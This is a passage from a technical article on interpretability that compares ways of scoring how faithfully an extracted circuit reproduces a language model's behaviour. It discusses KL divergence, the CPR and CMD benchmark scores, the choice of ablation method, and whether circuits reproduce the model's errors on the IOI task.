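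A common second test is to disable the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this test and calls it "completeness". A perfect circuit scores 0, because the model should do no better without the circuit than with everything disabled. The second circuit in the table passes this test too. When the components' contributions add up, the part outside the circuit contributes the total minus the circuit's share, so the second test gives the same information as the first. It adds information when components interact, for example when backup heads take over from disabled ones.

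Whether a circuit includes negative components depends largely on how a researcher selects its edges. Choosing the edges with the highest scores leaves out harmful ones, while choosing by the absolute value of the score lets strongly harmful edges in. Hanna and colleagues used absolute values so that their circuits could include negative components, though they note that choosing the highest scores would give better-performing circuits. In a task with prompts such as "diamonds, and other", where the answer is "gems", their fast gradient-based method EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit, but circuits based on exact patching scores did not do as well. They suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have reached its score by missing important negative heads.

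### Comparing the whole output

As a remedy, Heimersheim and Nanda point to a proposal that Conmy and colleagues made in 2023, which is to compare the circuit's whole output with the full model's by their KL divergence. If p is the full model's probability for a token and q the circuit's,

KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t)),

summed over every token t in the vocabulary. It is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a circuit that favours "Mary" too strongly gets a worse value, as does one that favours her too weakly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses this divergence as its definition of faithfulness and reports the circuit's accuracy separately.

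However, the two penalties are unequal. Suppose the full model gives the two names a combined probability of one half and a logit difference of 3, and the circuit differs from it in one respect.

| How the circuit's output differs | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Logit difference of 6 instead of 3 | 0.05 |
| Logit difference of 0 instead of 3 | 0.25 |
| Names have 25% of the probability instead of 50%, logit difference unchanged | 0.14 |

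Overshooting the correct logit difference by 3 is penalized a fifth as much as undershooting it by 3, because "John" already had little probability. The last row shows the metric's main drawback, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as tracking variation that researchers may not care about. A circuit that is worse at predicting that a name comes next, but just as good at choosing between the names, gets a larger penalty than one with twice the correct logit difference.

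We can separate these effects in the same way as for the log-probability. For a set S of candidate answers,

KL = KL(candidates or not) + P(S) · KL(among candidates) + (1 − P(S)) · KL(among other tokens),

where P(S) is the full model's total probability for the candidates. Only the middle term concerns the choice of name. A researcher who studies just that choice could report the middle term by itself, which keeps the penalty for overshoot and ignores changes elsewhere in the vocabulary.

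The KL divergence doesn't fully solve the problem in the first table either. The circuit that keeps +3 has the same logit difference as the full model, so if the names were the only tokens, its divergence would be 0. But a circuit is less likely to match the full model on every prompt than on average. If the omitted components add 1 to the logit difference on one prompt and subtract 1 on another, omitting them leaves the average unchanged, but the divergence is above 0 on both prompts.

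### Two scores for two aims

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the components that help the model perform a task, and others wanted every component with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. Mueller and colleagues therefore defined two scores. With f(k) for the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, they are

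- the integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, where higher is better,
- the integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, where 0 is best.

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and Mueller and colleagues estimate them from circuits of ten sizes, the smallest with 0.1% of the edges. Using many sizes helps to show when a method has left out negative components. In the example with +6 and −3, a method that adds all the helpful components first will produce a circuit with a faithfulness of 2 at some size, even if a smaller circuit happened to score exactly 1. The excess above 1 improves the method's CPR but worsens its CMD.

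The benchmark's results on the IOI task include the following.

| Method for ranking edges | CPR, GPT-2 small | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, Gemma-2 2B | CMD, Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 0.02 | – | – |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.97 | 0.03 | – | – |

A CPR of 3.20 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits had more than three times the full model's logit difference, with both measured relative to the empty circuit. The CMD of 0.04 must come from different circuits, because for any one series of circuits the CMD is at least as large as the distance between the CPR and 1. Mueller and colleagues built separate circuits for the two scores, selecting the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. The same EAP-IG scores gave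 a large overshoot when strongly negative edges were excluded and a close match when they could be included. This is good evidence that omitting these edges causes most of the overshoot.

Uniform gradient sampling learns which edges it can remove without changing the model's output. Its CPR of 0.97 is almost exactly what a circuit would get if it matched the model at every size, even though 0.97 looks poor beside 2.30.

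The benchmark's follow-up competition also had different winners on the two scores, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports. A combination of several ranking methods did best on CPR, scoring 2.43 for GPT-2 small on IOI. The strongest entry on CMD scored 0.02 on the same task. It reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges, filled the rest by magnitude, and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

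Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. With the benchmark's ten circuit sizes, the circuit that keeps half of the edges accounts for 40% of the weight, while the four circuits that keep 1% of the edges or fewer together account for about 1.4%. A ranking whose circuits recover nothing until they keep every edge still gets a CPR of 0.25, the same score as the random ranking got on GPT-2 small.

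Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show in *Slaying the Hydra* that, on a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B, both CPR and CMD gave better scores to a series of circuits that recovered the behaviour late and then overshot than to a series that recovered it early. Their own summary metric, the circuit recognition score, uses a logarithmic scale for circuit size so that small circuits count for more.

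They also disable the circuit within the full model and divide the effect by that of disabling all the components under study. To check that the circuit is specific to its task, they disable it on other tasks. If this removes 90% of the logit difference on IOI and an average of 30% on the other tasks, the net score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The check guards against circuits full of general-purpose components, but it may miss a head that raises the logits of all names, since such a head might not affect addition or grammar.

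Disabling components in groups also reduces the distortion from self-repair. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched GPT-2's Name Movers by themselves, the effect was 0.14, against 0.74 for the Backup Name Movers, so a ranking by single effects would put the backups first. They then ran experiments that held various later components at their clean values, to stop those components from compensating, and averaged the results. This gave the Name Movers a score of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

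### The ablation is part of the score

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the activations outside the circuit. The main options are zeros (zero ablation), averages over many prompts (mean ablation) and activations from one corrupted prompt (resample ablation, as in the procedure above).

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they mean-ablated whole heads at particular token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied these choices and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, while resample ablation and ablating at every position tended to lower it. The version Miller and colleagues consider closest to the original claim, which ablates edges at particular positions, had a median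 score well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. Both average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (300% + 60%) / 2 = 180%. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt were only 0.01 and the circuit's were still 3, that prompt would contribute 30,000% to the average. Miller and colleagues found outliers this large in the real data, and wide variation among ordinary prompts too, so the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

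More recent circuits are just as sensitive. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues and three circuits found by automated searches. All three searches aimed for a low KL divergence from the full model.

| IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Size | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
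| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last column replaces activations with constants chosen to keep the output close to the full model's. The Edge Pruning circuits match the model under resample ablation but overshoot it by almost half under mean ablation, so a KL objective doesn't prevent overshoot when the ablation changes.

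Each of these ablations leaves different information in place, so none is simply the correct one. Zero ablation removes everything a component does, while mean ablation removes what varies between prompts and keeps what they share, including any constant signal that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the components that raise all the candidate names, and mean ablation to those who want only the components that choose between names.

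They demonstrated the point on a tiny transformer that computes, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the letters' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation of this edge breaks the model but resample ablation has no effect, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. The two methods give different circuits even though the model's designers compiled it from a known program, which should have put its true circuit beyond dispute.

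The empty circuit's behavior also depends on the ablation method. In a task with three possible sports, Pythia-2.8B got about a third of its answers right, which is chance, when the whole model was mean-ablated. With resample ablation it got none right, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of another sport. A faithfulness of 0 therefore means that the model has no information about the correct sport under mean ablation, but has the wrong information under resample ablation.

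### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit that describes what a model does should also reproduce the model's wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on IOI by comparing the circuits' answers with the model's, prompt by prompt. Under mean ablation, the four circuits in the table agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors and the EAP-IG circuit 41.7%, although their faithfulness scores were nearly the same.

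Overshoot would produce this pattern. GPT-2 small errs on an IOI prompt when its logit difference is below 0, so a circuit that adds 1.5 on every prompt turns an error at −0.5 into a right answer at +1. But overshoot can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' circuit scores slightly below 1. Errors also tend to have logit differences near 0, so a small deviation can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers equally close to 0, the gap in agreement remained for all the IOI circuits.

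They then searched for heads that would restore the errors when added to Wang and colleagues' circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors but lost agreement on roughly 100 prompts that the model got right, so the overall agreement rate hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at that rate would see no reason to add the heads. Adding random heads or shifting the output by a constant worked less well.

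One of the restored errors shows why including the negative heads alone isn't enough. The model answered "Vanessa" where "Katie" was correct. The added heads made a Name Mover copy "Katie" less and a Negative Name Mover suppress "Katie" more. Both heads were in the original circuit, but without their usual inputs they favoured the right answer.

### Choosing a score

Overshoot is not a defect if the aim is to learn what makes the model succeed. For example, when looking for the parts that GPT-2 small needs to name "Mary", it is reasonable to leave out heads that lower the model's output for "Mary". CPR fits this aim, or the circuit recognition score if small circuits matter most. A higher CPR then means that the method found more helpful parts or fewer harmful ones, not that the circuit resembles the model more closely.

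CMD is the better of the benchmark's two scores for describing what the model does, including its uncertain and wrong answers. We would add the KL divergence over the candidates, calculated for each prompt, and the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduces. The full KL divergence is suitable if the description should also cover the rest of the vocabulary.

Under any of these scores, a circuit can match the model because it leaves out helpful and harmful parts of equal size. CMD and the KL divergence reduce the problem that Heimersheim and Nanda described but don't remove it. A more direct check is to add up the positive and negative contributions separately, for example with direct logit attribution, and report how much of each total the circuit keeps. In the first example, the circuit keeps 50% of the positive total and none of the negative total, which can't be seen from its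 faithfulness of 100%. The check is only approximate in a real model, because disabling the components outside the circuit changes what the remaining ones contribute.
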